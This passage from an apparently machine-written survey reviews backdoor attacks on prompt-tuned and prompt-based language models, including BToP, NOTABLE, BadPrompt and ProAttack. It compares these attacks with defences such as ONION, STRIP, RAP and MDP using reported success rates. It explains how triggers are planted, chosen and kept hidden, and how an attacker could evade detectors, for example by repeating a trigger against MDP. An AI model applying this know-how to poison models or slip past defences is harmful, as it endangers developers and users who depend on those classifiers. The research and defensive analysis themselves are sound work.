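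Existing comparisons of prompt-based and conventional fine-tuning don't separate the effects of several differences between them. Conventional fine-tuning uses the [CLS] token instead of [MASK], adds a randomly initialized layer, and may need to change the model more to learn the task. The attacks, triggers and amounts of data also differ between papers. A better experiment would plant target vectors at both [CLS] and [MASK] in one model, then fine-tune copies of it with each method, using the same examples and number of steps. A third group of copies could use a template but put a new layer on the [MASK] vector, which would separate the effect of the token from that of the layer. Measuring the distance between the output vector and its target before and after fine-tuning would detect changes too small to lower a success rate near 100%. Repeating the runs with a few correctly labelled texts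 that contain the trigger would show how much the backdoor's survival depends on the trigger being absent from the fine-tuning data.

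## Frozen models, trained prompts and poisoned prompts

Fine-tuning may erase a backdoor by accident, because it changes the downloaded weights. In prompt-tuning, the developer freezes those weights and trains only a few added vectors, so any backdoor stored in the weights remains.

Developers freeze models mainly to save storage. RoBERTa-large takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, so ten fully fine-tuned classifiers need 14 gigabytes. Ten prompt-tuned classifiers can share one copy of the model, and each needs only a small file of prompt vectors. As Wei and colleagues point out, a single poisoned model then puts every classifier that uses it at risk. The attacker would still have to query each classifier, since the same trigger can produce different labels in different tasks.

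### How P-tuning works

P-tuning turns some words of the template into vectors that training can adjust. To detect spam, Wei and colleagues put the email before the question "Is it a spam? Answer: [MASK]" and used "No" and "Yes" as label words. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model looks up the input vectors for the email and the fixed words of the template.
2. For "Answer:", it uses trainable vectors, which start out as the ordinary vectors for those tokens.
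3. The sequence passes through the frozen layers, and the output layer scores "No" and "Yes" at [MASK].
4. The training algorithm traces the loss back through the frozen layers and changes only the trainable vectors.

Training therefore looks for the prompt vectors P that minimise

L(P) = −Σ log p([MASK] = v_y | P, x; θ)

where x is a text, v_y is the correct label word and θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed. In the original version of P-tuning, a small extra network produces the prompt vectors, and training adjusts that network too. Wei and colleagues put the number of trainable weights at about 0.01% of the number in fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million weights, that is room for roughly 35 vectors of 1,024 numbers.

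Researchers don't use the name "P-tuning" consistently. Wei and colleagues always freeze the language model, but the training objective in *BadPrompt* includes the model's weights as well as the prompt's. Mei and colleagues don't say which version they used to test NOTABLE. Their backdoored RoBERTa-large reached 77.6% accuracy on BoolQ, against 69.5% for Wei and colleagues' clean frozen model, so NOTABLE's results with trained prompts may not come from a frozen model.

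### How P-tuning v2 works

P-tuning adds its vectors only at the input, and their influence has to pass through every frozen layer. P-tuning v2 adds trained vectors to each layer's attention. In attention, a token's query q is compared with a key k_j for every token j, and the result determines how much of that token's value u_j it takes in:

output = Σ_j a_j u_j, with a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

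Here d is the length of the keys. P-tuning v2 adds extra pairs of keys and values to these sums. Every real token can draw on these pairs as if they were additional tokens, but they correspond to no text. On RTE, Wei and colleagues added 128 pairs per layer to RoBERTa-large, which makes 128 × 2 × 1,024 × 24, or about 6.3 million, trained parameters, about 1.8% of the model's size. On BoolQ they added 8 pairs per layer, or about 0.1%.

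P-tuning v2 classifiers usually have no label words. A newly trained layer reads the vector at [CLS], as in conventional fine-tuning.

A frozen model's output still depends on the prompt. The attention weights a_j always add up to one, so the added pairs take attention away from the real tokens. Suppose [CLS] gives 60% of its attention to a trigger in some layer. If the added pairs take half of the total, the trigger's share falls to 30%, which might be too little to produce the planted vector. Training on clean data doesn't optimize the prompt to suppress a trigger, but the prompt could still do so by accident. This seems more likely with P-tuning v2, which adds pairs in every layer.

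### Attack success on frozen models

Wei and colleagues poisoned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa with six triggers each and adapted them to six classification tasks. The tasks had between 2,490 and 9,427 training examples, far more than in few-shot learning. They used P-tuning for BToP, which attacks [MASK], and P-tuning v2 for NeuBA and POR, which attack [CLS]. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the four models, in percent.

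| Task | Classes | BToP, P-tuning | NeuBA, P-tuning v2 | POR, P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2 | 100 | 11.1–100 | 99.0–100 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 99.9–100 | 19.7–99.5 | 92.9–100 |
| AG News | 4 | 99.7–100 | 99.9–100 | 74.0–100 |
| Yelp-5 | 5 | 99.3–99.6 | 16.6–97.4 | 18.8–100 |
| Enron spam | 2 | 76.3–91.8 | 13.1–59.8 | 26.6–98.8 |
| SMS spam | 2 | 99.9–100 | 67.1–100 | 21.6–98.8 |

BToP reached at least 99% in 20 of its 24 settings. NeuBA did so in nine and POR in ten of their combined 48 settings. Wei and colleagues conclude that P-tuning is more vulnerable than P-tuning v2, but the attack, the poisoned token, the number of trained weights and the presence of a new classification layer all changed along with the tuning method. Any of these changes could explain the difference. NeuBA's training also failed to converge on some models.

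A later experiment by Wei and colleagues may not separate them, because it may have used P-tuning for BToP instead of the reported P-tuning v2. Wei and colleagues added an extra loss to BToP and POR, planted the backdoors in RoBERTa-base, and write that they adapted both to AG News with P-tuning v2. With the weakest version of one such loss, BToP still succeeded in 100% of cases. But its clean accuracy was 88.8%, exactly what BToP had scored with P-tuning on the same model and task, while P-tuning v2 had given 92% to 93%.

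The same experiment helps answer whether a trigger reliably produces the same label when there are more than two classes, which BToP's original results left open. Wei and colleagues gave the classifier each trigger by itself, noted the label, and then counted how often the trigger produced that label when inserted in a news text. It did so in 100% of cases for BToP and 99% for POR, so an attacker can learn a trigger's label from a single query, at least on this task. The figures don't show whether the six triggers together covered all four classes.

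### Reading the lower success rates

For the main results, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers led to a wrong label. They seem to have left out texts that the classifier already got wrong, since NeuBA's success rate on RTE with BERT-large was 11.1%, lower than that classifier's 28.9% error rate on clean texts.

With this way of counting, triggers that all lead to the same class would score about 50% on a balanced two-class task, 75% on AG News and 80% on Yelp-5. Some of the middling results are close to these values, such as POR's 74.0% on AG News with BERT-large and NeuBA's 81.0% and 82.6% on Yelp-5 with the two BERT models. In these cases the triggers may have worked but reached only one class. Rates far below these values, such as 11.1% on RTE or 18.8% on Yelp-5, suggest that the triggers had lost most of their effect.

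Most messages in the SMS spam dataset are legitimate, so the overall success rate is weighted towards them. With BERT-large, POR succeeded on only 21.6% of messages overall, but on 52.4% when Wei and colleagues gave both classes equal weight. If about 87% of the messages are legitimate, these figures imply that triggers caused the model to classify about 94% of spam messages as legitimate and only about 11% of legitimate messages as spam. The attack therefore worked well for a spammer's purposes despite its low overall success rate.

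BToP fell short of 99% in four settings, all on Enron spam, a set of emails. The label words are an unlikely cause, because BToP succeeded almost every time on the text message classifier, which used the same question and label words. Enron emails are much longer than text messages, and a single trigger may have less influence on a long text. Shen and colleagues also found that POR was weaker on Enron than on short texts.

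BToP also lowered the clean accuracy of some frozen models. The largest loss in the study was 11 percentage points, for RoBERTa-large on Yelp-5. RoBERTa-base lost 5.6 points on the same dataset, and RoBERTa-large lost 5.0 on BoolQ. BToP lowered accuracy by more than one point in 12 of its 24 settings, although Wei and colleagues describe most of the differences across all three attacks as smaller than 1%. A developer who knows what accuracy to expect from the clean model might notice an 11-point loss but could easily miss most of the others.

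Wei and colleagues also tested a version of POR that fixes the output vector of every token, using two datasets that require the model to find names in text. P-tuning doesn't support this task, so they used P-tuning v2. The attack succeeded in 50.9% to 99.5% of cases. The F1 score, which combines how many names the model finds with how many of its answers are right, fell by 75 to 86 points from about 85. With a trigger present, the model tended to put every token in the same class, as one would expect if they all have the same vector.

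### More training data

More clean data can weaken a backdoor when the developer trains all the weights. To see whether this also happens with a frozen model, Wei and colleagues planted POR in RoBERTa-base and adapted the model to AG News with training sets of different sizes. The attack success rate declined gradually with fine-tuning as the training set grew, but stayed high with prompt-tuning.

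They also plotted the output vectors of classifiers trained on 6,000 examples. The vectors for triggered texts were close to the planted vector after prompt-tuning but far from it after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues saw the same contrast in their single example with POR. A plot of this type reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances, but the signs of the vectors' entries support the same conclusion. In settings where the attack worked well, more than 90% of the signs usually matched the planted vector on triggered texts, and fewer than 70% did on clean texts.

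This is better evidence about freezing than most comparisons between papers, because the attack, the model and the task stayed the same, but it covers only one of each. POR attacks [CLS], so the experiment also gives little evidence about how well BToP would work under prompt-based fine-tuning with the same amounts of data. Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a backdoor, since the best NeuBA triggers still worked after fine-tuning on the full SST-2 dataset.

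Wei and colleagues call prompt-tuning "immune to catastrophic forgetting", which is true of the model's weights because they don't change. But the attack can still fail. The triggers that failed on RTE and Yelp-5 did so in frozen models, so either the added vectors suppressed the model's response to them or the poisoning had never made that response strong enough.

### Two very different results on BoolQ

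BToP succeeded on about 99.9% of BoolQ texts in Wei and colleagues' experiments, but on only 15.3% in one test by Mei and colleagues. The two tests had little in common besides the attack and the dataset. Mei and colleagues' test with hand-written prompts helps to connect them.

| | Wei and colleagues | Mei and colleagues, hand-written prompt | Mei and colleagues, automatic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
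| Success rate | About 99.9% | 80.1% | 15.3% |
| Model | BERT and RoBERTa, base and large | BERT-base | BERT-base |
| Weights trained | Prompt vectors only | Whole model | Whole model |
| Template | Partly trained | Written by hand | Found by an algorithm |
| Counted as success | Any of six triggers causes an error | The intended wrong label | The intended wrong label |

The two results from Mei and colleagues differ by 65 percentage points, and the prompt is the only difference they report, so the kind of prompt accounts for most of the gap. Wei and colleagues chose the label words "No" and "Yes" themselves and trained only part of the template. Their setting is therefore closer to the hand-written one, and the more relevant comparison is between 99.9% and 80.1%.

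Freezing the model could explain some of the remaining 20 points, but so could the counting method. If one trigger fails on a fifth of the texts, any of the other five can still make up for it in Wei and colleagues' count.

The classifiers were also poor. With P-tuning, three of the four clean models had an accuracy of about 62% on BoolQ. About 62% of the questions have the answer "yes", so always answering "yes" would do equally well. If these classifiers answered "yes" to nearly every question, almost all their correct answers were "yes", and one trigger leading to "no" was enough for a success rate near 100%. In that case, the result shows that the attacker could turn "yes" into "no", but not that they could turn "no" into "yes". The 15.3% comes from a retrained model with an automatically found prompt, so it is not evidence that a frozen model would resist BToP.

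### Poison in the prompt

Attackers can also leave the pre-trained model unchanged and poison the prompt that the developer adds to it. *PPT* (2022), by Du, Zhao and colleagues, puts the backdoor in the prompt vectors and uses rare words as triggers. The attacker trains the vectors on clean texts with correct labels and on texts containing a trigger with the target label. The victim then combines the finished prompt with a model. In BToP, by contrast, the backdoor is in the model and the user's own prompt is harmless. A victim of PPT can remove the backdoor by discarding the prompt and training a new one.

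Wei and colleagues doubt that this is a realistic threat. They argue that users have little reason to download a prompt, since training one takes little compute, and that the attacker needs data from the victim's task or a similar one. The objection is weaker for people who have no labelled data or who pay someone else to train the prompt.

### Poison in a finished classifier

In *BadPrompt*, a user uploads a few labelled examples to a service provider, which trains a classifier with continuous prompts and returns it with a backdoor. The provider starts from a clean language model, so checking that model beforehand doesn't reveal the backdoor. The provider trains the prompt and the model's weights together, so the user has to accept the whole classifier.

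With 16 examples per class, every poisoned example takes up a noticeable share of the data. In the *BadPrompt* experiments, two older attacks reached high success rates but lowered clean accuracy to around 50% on two-class tasks, which is no better than guessing. BadPrompt tries to avoid this with more carefully chosen triggers. The attacker first trains a clean classifier, draws random combinations of words from examples of the target class, and keeps those that the classifier most confidently assigns to that class. For each candidate, the attacker then computes

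γ = cos(h_t, average of h_x over all examples of other classes)

where h_t and h_x are the clean model's vectors for the candidate and for an example. The cosine is high when two vectors point in similar directions. The attacker drops candidates with a high γ, because a trigger that resembles ordinary texts of other classes could make the model misclassify those texts even without a trigger.

From the remaining candidates, the method is supposed to learn which trigger suits each text best. The probability of choosing candidate i for text x is

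p(i | x) = exp(a · e_i + b · e_x) / Σ_k exp(a · e_k + b · e_x)

Here e_i is the candidate's vector, e_x is the text's vector, and a and b are the two halves of a learned vector. A random choice has no gradient, so during training the attacker replaces it with a weighted mixture of the candidates' vectors.

As written, however, this formula can't adapt the trigger to the text. The term b · e_x is the same for every candidate, so exp(b · e_x) is a factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator. It cancels out, and the probabilities depend only on the candidates. The code may differ from the formula, but if it doesn't, the method learns which triggers work well in general.

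With P-tuning on SST-2, BadPrompt had a success rate of 99.2% and a clean accuracy of 92.2%. When the attacker kept the candidates with a high γ, the success rate was nearly the same at 98.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 77.9%. Always using the single top candidate gave a success rate of 96.4% and a clean accuracy of 80.4%. Removing high-γ candidates and choosing among the rest therefore mainly protected clean accuracy on this dataset.

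Some of BadPrompt's success may not require a backdoor. Its triggers are words that a clean classifier already associates with the target class, and adding strongly positive words to a negative review can change a clean classifier's prediction. Testing the same triggers on a clean classifier would show how much the poisoning adds. The attack also depends on the victim using the classifier unchanged, and it did much worse when Mei and colleagues retrained the model.

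### Correctly labelled poison

The attacks on finished prompts and classifiers need triggered examples with false labels, which someone inspecting the training data could notice. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, avoid false labels by using the prompt itself as the trigger. Their attack, ProAttack, gives some training examples of the target class a special prompt and all other examples a different one, while keeping every label correct. Because the special prompt appears only with the target class, the model can learn to choose that class whenever it sees this prompt, regardless of the text's content.

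The attack requires the victim to accept training examples that already contain the attacker's prompts. The attacker must also get the special prompt into the input later. This is harder than inserting a rare word, because the developer, not the person who submits the text, normally supplies the template.

ProAttack's prompts contain a mask token, but Zhao and colleagues pass the model's feature vector to a new classification layer, so the classifier has no label words. The attack therefore doesn't exploit the prediction at [MASK] as BToP does. The result is evidence that a fixed phrase around the text can work as a trigger, and it would probably hold for other kinds of classifier too.

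ProAttack succeeded on 100% of the texts when BERT-base was trained on the full SST-2 dataset, and clean accuracy was 91.7%, practically the same as without the attack. The attack reduced clean accuracy more in few-shot tests. The table shows results for BERT-large on SST-2 with 16 examples per class.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.8% | 88.3% |
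| 4 | 41.1% | 81.9% |
| 6 | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 96.5% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 80.4% |

Eight poisoned examples are half of the target class, so the attacker needs to control a large part of a small dataset. The number needed also varies between datasets. Zhao and colleagues write that six were enough for over 95% success on four datasets with GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters. They list the film-review dataset MR as one of the four but report 63.8% success on it. They may have meant the grammar dataset CoLA, for which they report 97.4%.

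They also compare ProAttack with BToP, for which they report success rates between 91.5% and 99.9%. These figures may describe a different attack. BToP plants single rare tokens and uses no labels, but they list it among the attacks that change labels, and their example of its trigger is "Videos Loading Replay", a phrase that Xu and colleagues found in an untampered model for AToP.

*Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) aims to make correctly labelled poison work with fewer examples. According to the paper, attacks like ProAttack need a lot of poisoned data, and prompts other than the planted one can set off the backdoor. Its method, Contrastive Shortcut Injection, is based on the idea that a model relies more on a trigger that contrasts strongly with the texts carrying it. The attacker therefore uses the model's activations to choose both the trigger prompt and the examples to poison.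 The paper reports high success rates at low poisoning rates in both full-dataset and few-shot training.

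## Catching triggered inputs with little data

A developer who can't be sure that a downloaded model is clean can inspect each text as it arrives and reject or repair the suspicious ones. This doesn't require changing the model or knowing the trigger. But most of these defences flag a text when a score crosses a threshold, and in few-shot learning the developer may have only 32 labelled texts to choose that threshold.

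### Deleting words that don't fit

A token like "cf" looks out of place in a film review. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use this to find triggers. They measure how unnatural a text is by its perplexity under GPT-2, a model that predicts each word from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_j log p(w_j | earlier words))

Here n is the number of words, and a higher perplexity means a less predictable text. ONION deletes one word at a time and recomputes the perplexity. A word's suspicion score is how much the perplexity falls when that word is deleted. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

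In "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition", the trigger "mn" scored 148.8. But the scores of triggers and ordinary words overlap. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in another review, and the word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean one, so no threshold could remove "mb" and keep "soccer". Removing a word like "soccer" rarely changes a review's sentiment, though. Over several attacks, models and datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one.

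ONION helps only if it removes the trigger. Qi and colleagues tested it on 912 triggered SST-2 texts, using a BERT model with a rare-word backdoor. ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of them, and the attack succeeded on 18% of these. The attack succeeded on all of the other 222, no matter how many ordinary words ONION had removed.

A developer with no clean texts to spare can set the threshold to zero and delete every word whose removal lowers the perplexity. On SST-2, this cut the success rate of a rare-word backdoor in BERT from 100% to about 16% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

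### ONION against BToP and NOTABLE

Xu and colleagues tried the zero-threshold version on their own attacks, with a larger GPT-2. The table shows success rates in percent for BToP and for the five-token AToP phrases, which they had found in an untampered model.

| Attack | Hate speech, unfiltered | Hate speech, filtered | SST, unfiltered | SST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | 99.6 | 87.9 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
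| AToP | 51.1 | 17.9 | 62.6 | 14.4 |

The filter lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points on hate speech and 2.5 on SST. It worked much better against AToP than BToP, probably because a five-token trigger phrase can fail if any one word is deleted, whereas a BToP trigger is a single token that works whenever the filter misses it.

BToP's 79.7% is surprisingly high compared with the 16% that Qi and colleagues measured with the same rule on similar reviews. Part of the gap must come from how Xu and colleagues count successes, since any of six triggers can produce one. Suppose the filter misses each trigger in 24% of texts, as in the breakdown of the 912 reviews, and three of the six triggers lead to the wrong label. If the misses are independent, at least one of the three gets through in 1 − 0.76³, or 56%, of texts. An attacker who can submit the same text several times has this advantage in practice.

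The trigger's position may also matter. In two of the four templates, it is the first word of the text, where GPT-2 has no earlier words to compare it with. The success rate on SST varied by ±19.9 points between templates, which fits this explanation, but Xu and colleagues don't give results for each template.

Mei and colleagues tested NOTABLE against the defences ONION and RAP. For each dataset, they tried several thresholds and reported the attack's lowest success rate, so a developer who has to choose a threshold in advance could see a higher rate.

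| Defence | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ONION | 29.7 | 100.0 | 91.5 |
| RAP | 98.8 | 90.8 | 89.5 |

Mei and colleagues attribute ONION's failure on IMDB to the length of the reviews. Perplexity is an average over all words, so a single strange word affects it less in a long text. Suppose −log p is 4 for every ordinary word and 14 for the trigger. If a review has 20 ordinary words, the perplexity drops from 88 to 55 when the trigger is deleted, which gives the trigger a score of 33. If the review has 230 words, the perplexity drops only from 57 to 55, and the score is about 2.

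Length can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of ordinary words shrink as well, so a threshold suited to long texts could still separate them from triggers. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) set ONION's threshold on IMDB itself, and ONION missed only 7.7% of texts with a rare-word trigger. But *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) also reports that ONION fails on IMDB. Mei and colleagues don't list their thresholds. An attack success rate of 100% would be hard to explain if they had included one near zero, since deleting "cf" should nearly always lower the perplexity a little.

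Mei and colleagues say ONION struggles on Twitter because tweets already contain so many nonsense words that one more hardly changes the perplexity. Yang and colleagues found that ONION missed more than half of the triggered tweets. Their explanation is that insults are often rare words too, so ONION deletes them along with the trigger, and the classifier then labels the tweet inoffensive. If the attacker wanted that label, the attack succeeds even though the trigger is gone.

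ONION is also slow on long texts, because GPT-2 has to process the text once for every word in it. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* reports that ONION takes 1.52 seconds per text on average.

### Looking for predictions that don't change

A strong trigger overrides the rest of the text. Yang and colleagues inserted "cf" into strings of 200 random words, and a backdoored BERT still gave the attacker's label 99.6% of the time. The defences STRIP and RAP therefore alter the text and flag it if the prediction stays the same.

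STRIP began as a defence for image classifiers. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method on Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to text and audio. (They are a different team from the one behind prompt-based fine-tuning.) STRIP makes several copies of a text, replaces a different random selection of words in each, and computes the entropy of the classifier's output for every copy:

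H = −Σ_i y_i log₂ y_i

where y_i is the probability of class i. An output of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.08, and one of 60% and 40% has 0.97. STRIP adds up the entropies of all copies and flags the text if the total is low. The formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each copy, so it would overlook a clean text whose copies flip confidently from one class to the other.

Researchers judge such detectors by two error rates. The false rejection rate is the share of clean texts that the detector flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered texts that it misses. In the original experiments, which used kinds of neural network older than BERT, STRIP missed an average of 1.1% of triggered texts with the false rejection rate set to 3%.

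RAP uses a single, carefully designed disturbance. The defender picks a rare word such as "mb" and trains only its input vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Let Δ be the drop in the probability of a chosen class when this word is put at the start of a clean text. Training minimises the average of

λ · max(0, c_low − Δ) + max(0, Δ − c_up)

over clean texts from that class. The loss is zero when the drop is between c_low, for instance 0.1, and c_up, and λ sets the balance between the two limits. The upper limit keeps the word from becoming so disruptive that it also overrides a trigger. In use, RAP classifies each text with and without the added word and flags it if the probability hardly falls. This takes two predictions per text, but the defender has to choose which class to protect, or train a word for every class.

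Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT models with a single rare trigger word. They set the thresholds to reject 1% of the clean texts used for tuning. The table gives false acceptance rates in percent.

| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.9 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| Yelp | 31.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Twitter | 10.8 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 72.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 |

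STRIP did much worse than in its original tests. Yang and colleagues explain that Gao and colleagues assumed each text would contain several trigger words, so at least one would remain after STRIP replaced some of the words. When a text has only one trigger word, STRIP sometimes replaces it, and the prediction then changes as it would for a clean text.

RAP also worked on backdoored models that the user had fine-tuned on clean data, missing at most 8.9% of triggered texts. That makes its failure against NOTABLE more puzzling. Mei and colleagues suggest that a prompt-based model spreads its output over the whole vocabulary instead of a few classes, so adding RAP's word shifts the prediction for triggered texts much less. As stated, this can't explain the failure, because RAP flags texts whose predictions hardly shift, and a smaller shift would make triggered texts easier to catch.

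The explanation works better for clean texts. In the film review example at the start, "great" and "terrible" together had only 28.7% of the probability. If RAP's word lowers the share of "terrible" among the two label words from 95% to 75%, the probability of "terrible" over the whole vocabulary falls by 5.7 points. Clean and triggered texts would then both show small changes. A defender could avoid this by rescaling the label words' probabilities to sum to one before applying RAP, but Mei and colleagues don't report trying it.

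### MDP and the few labelled examples

MDP, short for masking-differential prompting, is a defence designed for few-shot classifiers. Xi and colleagues presented it in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*. It hides random words of the input and checks how much the prediction at [MASK] changes relative to the labelled examples:

1. The defender runs each labelled example through the model and stores the probabilities of all vocabulary words at [MASK]. These stored distributions are the anchors, 32 of them for two classes and 16 shots.
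2. For a new text, MDP computes the same distribution and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from every anchor. This gives a list of distances.
3. MDP replaces a random 20% of the text's words with [MASK] and computes the distances again.
4. It compares the two lists by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the anchors are in the same order of distance and −1 if the order is reversed.
5. It repeats the masking, 50 times in the experiments, and flags the text if the correlation varies more than a threshold allows.

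Suppose four anchors are at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.4 from a triggered text. Masking an ordinary word might change the distances to 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.1. One of the six pairs of anchors has changed order, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Masking the trigger might change the distances to 1.3, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, which reverses the order completely and gives a correlation of −1. If eight of ten maskings give a correlation of 1 and two give −1, the standard deviation of the correlations is 0.8. For a clean text with eight correlations of 1 and two of 0.67, it is 0.13.

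MDP can also train the prompt so that masking has less effect on the predictions for clean texts. This requires, or at least works best with, a prompt made of trainable vectors.

Xi and colleagues tested MDP on RoBERTa-large with 16 shots, five datasets of short sentences and five attacks. Two attacks used rare words as triggers, one in the usual way and the other by changing only the words' input vectors. The other three used a whole sentence or combinations of words. The team set each threshold to reject about 5% of the clean training texts. The table shows the false acceptance rates (%) averaged over the five attacks, and the last row shows the average false rejection rates.

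| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.8 | 17.8 | 51.0 | 2.2 |
| MR (film reviews) | 76.0 | 29.4 | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| CR (product reviews) | 85.1 | 19.4 | 46.4 | 4.2 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 85.5 | 24.7 | 38.6 | 8.4 |
| TREC (six types of question) | 77.0 | 41.8 | 59.5 | 4.9 |
| Clean texts rejected, all datasets | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

MDP missed about 5% of triggered texts overall, while ONION, the next best method, missed about 27%. ONION missed fewer than MDP in three of the 25 cases, once on CR and twice on SUBJ, although Xi and colleagues write that MDP missed the fewest in every case. RAP was the best method in Yang and colleagues' tests but did much worse than ONION here, probably because it has to learn its word from the few labelled texts, which ONION uses only to set its threshold.

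One baseline result, for ONION against a rare-word attack on SST-2, is doubtful. The paper reports that ONION missed 9.3% of triggered texts and rejected 2.8% of clean ones. It also reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.64, which is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered text as more suspicious than a random clean one. If those error rates came from applying a threshold to a single score, the AUC would have to be at least 0.88. Xi and colleagues may have computed the AUC and the error rates in different ways.

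MDP depends heavily on its anchors. When Xi and colleagues instead measured only how much the confidence in the predicted class varied, the false acceptance rate for one attack on SST-2 rose from 4.8% to 55.5%. MDP's error rates fell steadily as the number of shots rose from 4 to 64.

MDP was considerably weaker with templates made of real words. Its average false acceptance rate was between 21% and 27% on MR, CR, SUBJ and TREC, close to ONION's on CR and SUBJ. Xi and colleagues think that trainable vectors leave more room to make clean texts insensitive to masking. This seriously limits MDP as a defense against BToP, because BToP's original experiments used no templates with trainable vectors.

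### The theorem and the length of the text

Xi and colleagues also prove that an attacker faces a trade-off between making the attack strong and keeping it undetected. The proof covers a much simpler setting than the experiments, with one anchor and a vocabulary of only two words, + and −. The text has n tokens, exactly one of which is the trigger. MDP masks one token at a time and compares divergences directly instead of using rank correlations.

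The attacker wants the model to predict +. Whenever the trigger is visible, the probability of + is at least κ⁺, which is above one half. When MDP masks the trigger, the probability is at most κ⁻, which is below one half. If the anchor gives + a probability of p*, the divergence of a prediction p from the anchor is

h(p) = p log(p/p*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p*))

To stay below the detection threshold γ, the attack has to satisfy

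|h(κ⁺) − h(κ⁻)| ≤ γ · n/√(n − 1)

The right-hand side follows from the standard deviation. There are n ways to mask one token. In the case with the least variation, n − 1 of them give h(κ⁺) and one gives h(κ⁻). The standard deviation of these n values is the gap between h(κ⁺) and h(κ⁻) times √(n − 1)/n. Requiring it to be at most γ gives the inequality.

The factor n/√(n − 1) is roughly the square root of n, so a longer text allows the attacker a larger gap. If p* is 0.1, κ⁻ is 0.2 and κ⁺ is 0.9, the gap is 1.71 with natural logarithms. The table shows the largest gap that escapes detection with a threshold of 0.2.

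| Tokens in the text | n/√(n − 1) | Largest undetected gap | Does this attack escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.67 | No |
| 20 | 4.6 | 0.92 | No |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.43 | No |
| 100 | 10.1 | 2.01 | Yes |
| 200 | 14.2 | 2.84 | Yes |

In a long text, masking one random token rarely hits the trigger, so the rare large change adds little to the standard deviation.

The method that Xi and colleagues tested avoids this particular problem by masking 20% of the words, so the trigger disappears from about a fifth of the copies whatever the length of the text. Under the same simplifications, the factor becomes 1/√(0.2 × 0.8), or 2.5, for every n. However, masking more words also disturbs clean texts more and may force the defender to raise γ. The experiments don't show the net effect on long texts, because the average text length in the five datasets was between 10 and 24 words.

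### Why triggered texts are both stable and sensitive

A triggered text's prediction hardly changes while the trigger is present but changes sharply once it is gone. STRIP can therefore catch triggered texts by flagging unusually stable predictions, provided the trigger stays in the altered copies of the text. MDP can catch them by flagging unusually sensitive predictions if the trigger is removed from some of the copies.

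The settings in Xi and colleagues' experiments favoured MDP. They ran STRIP with five copies of each text and replaced 25% of the words in each copy. A single trigger word has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of staying in all five, so about three quarters of the triggered texts had at least one copy without it. Xi and colleagues attribute STRIP's poor results to the small number of training texts, which STRIP uses as its source of replacement words, but the loss of the trigger probably contributed. MDP's 50 maskings hide a single trigger word about ten times.

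STRIP also relies on the predictions for clean texts changing when it inserts words from other texts, whereas MDP relies on them staying the same when it inserts [MASK], which filled 12% of positions during the model's pre-training.

An attacker could exploit the difference by repeating the trigger. If a text contains three copies of "cf" and each one works alone, 20% masking removes all three with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. This would usually never happen in 50 maskings, so the text would appear stable under MDP. STRIP would be more likely to catch it. Xi and colleagues didn't test this, since they used one trigger per text. Triggers that need several words together are easier for MDP to catch, because masking any of the words disables them. On SST-2 and CR, MDP caught every text with such a trigger.

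### Attacks that MDP has yet to face

The MDP experiments tested five attacks, and the attackers had the later task's training data. The five did not include BToP or NOTABLE. Xi and colleagues left BToP to future work, on the mistaken grounds that its attacker must know the developer's exact template.

MDP might well detect BToP, because a single token moves the mask vector to a distant target and hiding that token should move it back. But the weaker results without trainable vectors suggest that MDP would miss more than 5% of triggered texts, and an attacker with six triggers could try each in turn. NOTABLE adds the problem of long reviews. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cautions that MDP, though effective against earlier attacks, might not stop more advanced ones, and calls for tests with only one labelled example or none.

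UNMASK, a later defence from *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applies a similar idea to masked diffusion models. It hides each word of the user's prompt in turn and compares the model's predicted answer before and after. A planted trigger affects the answer regardless of the surrounding words, and UNMASK uses a statistical test to find words that behave this way. The comparison needs only one prediction step and takes a fraction of the time needed to write the full answer.

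## Finding and removing the planted response in the model

Filters have to examine every text for as long as the classifier is in use. A developer could instead search the downloaded model for a backdoor once, before building anything on it, and discard or repair the model if one is found. This search is difficult because the developer knows neither the trigger nor the response it produces.

### Searching for trigger words

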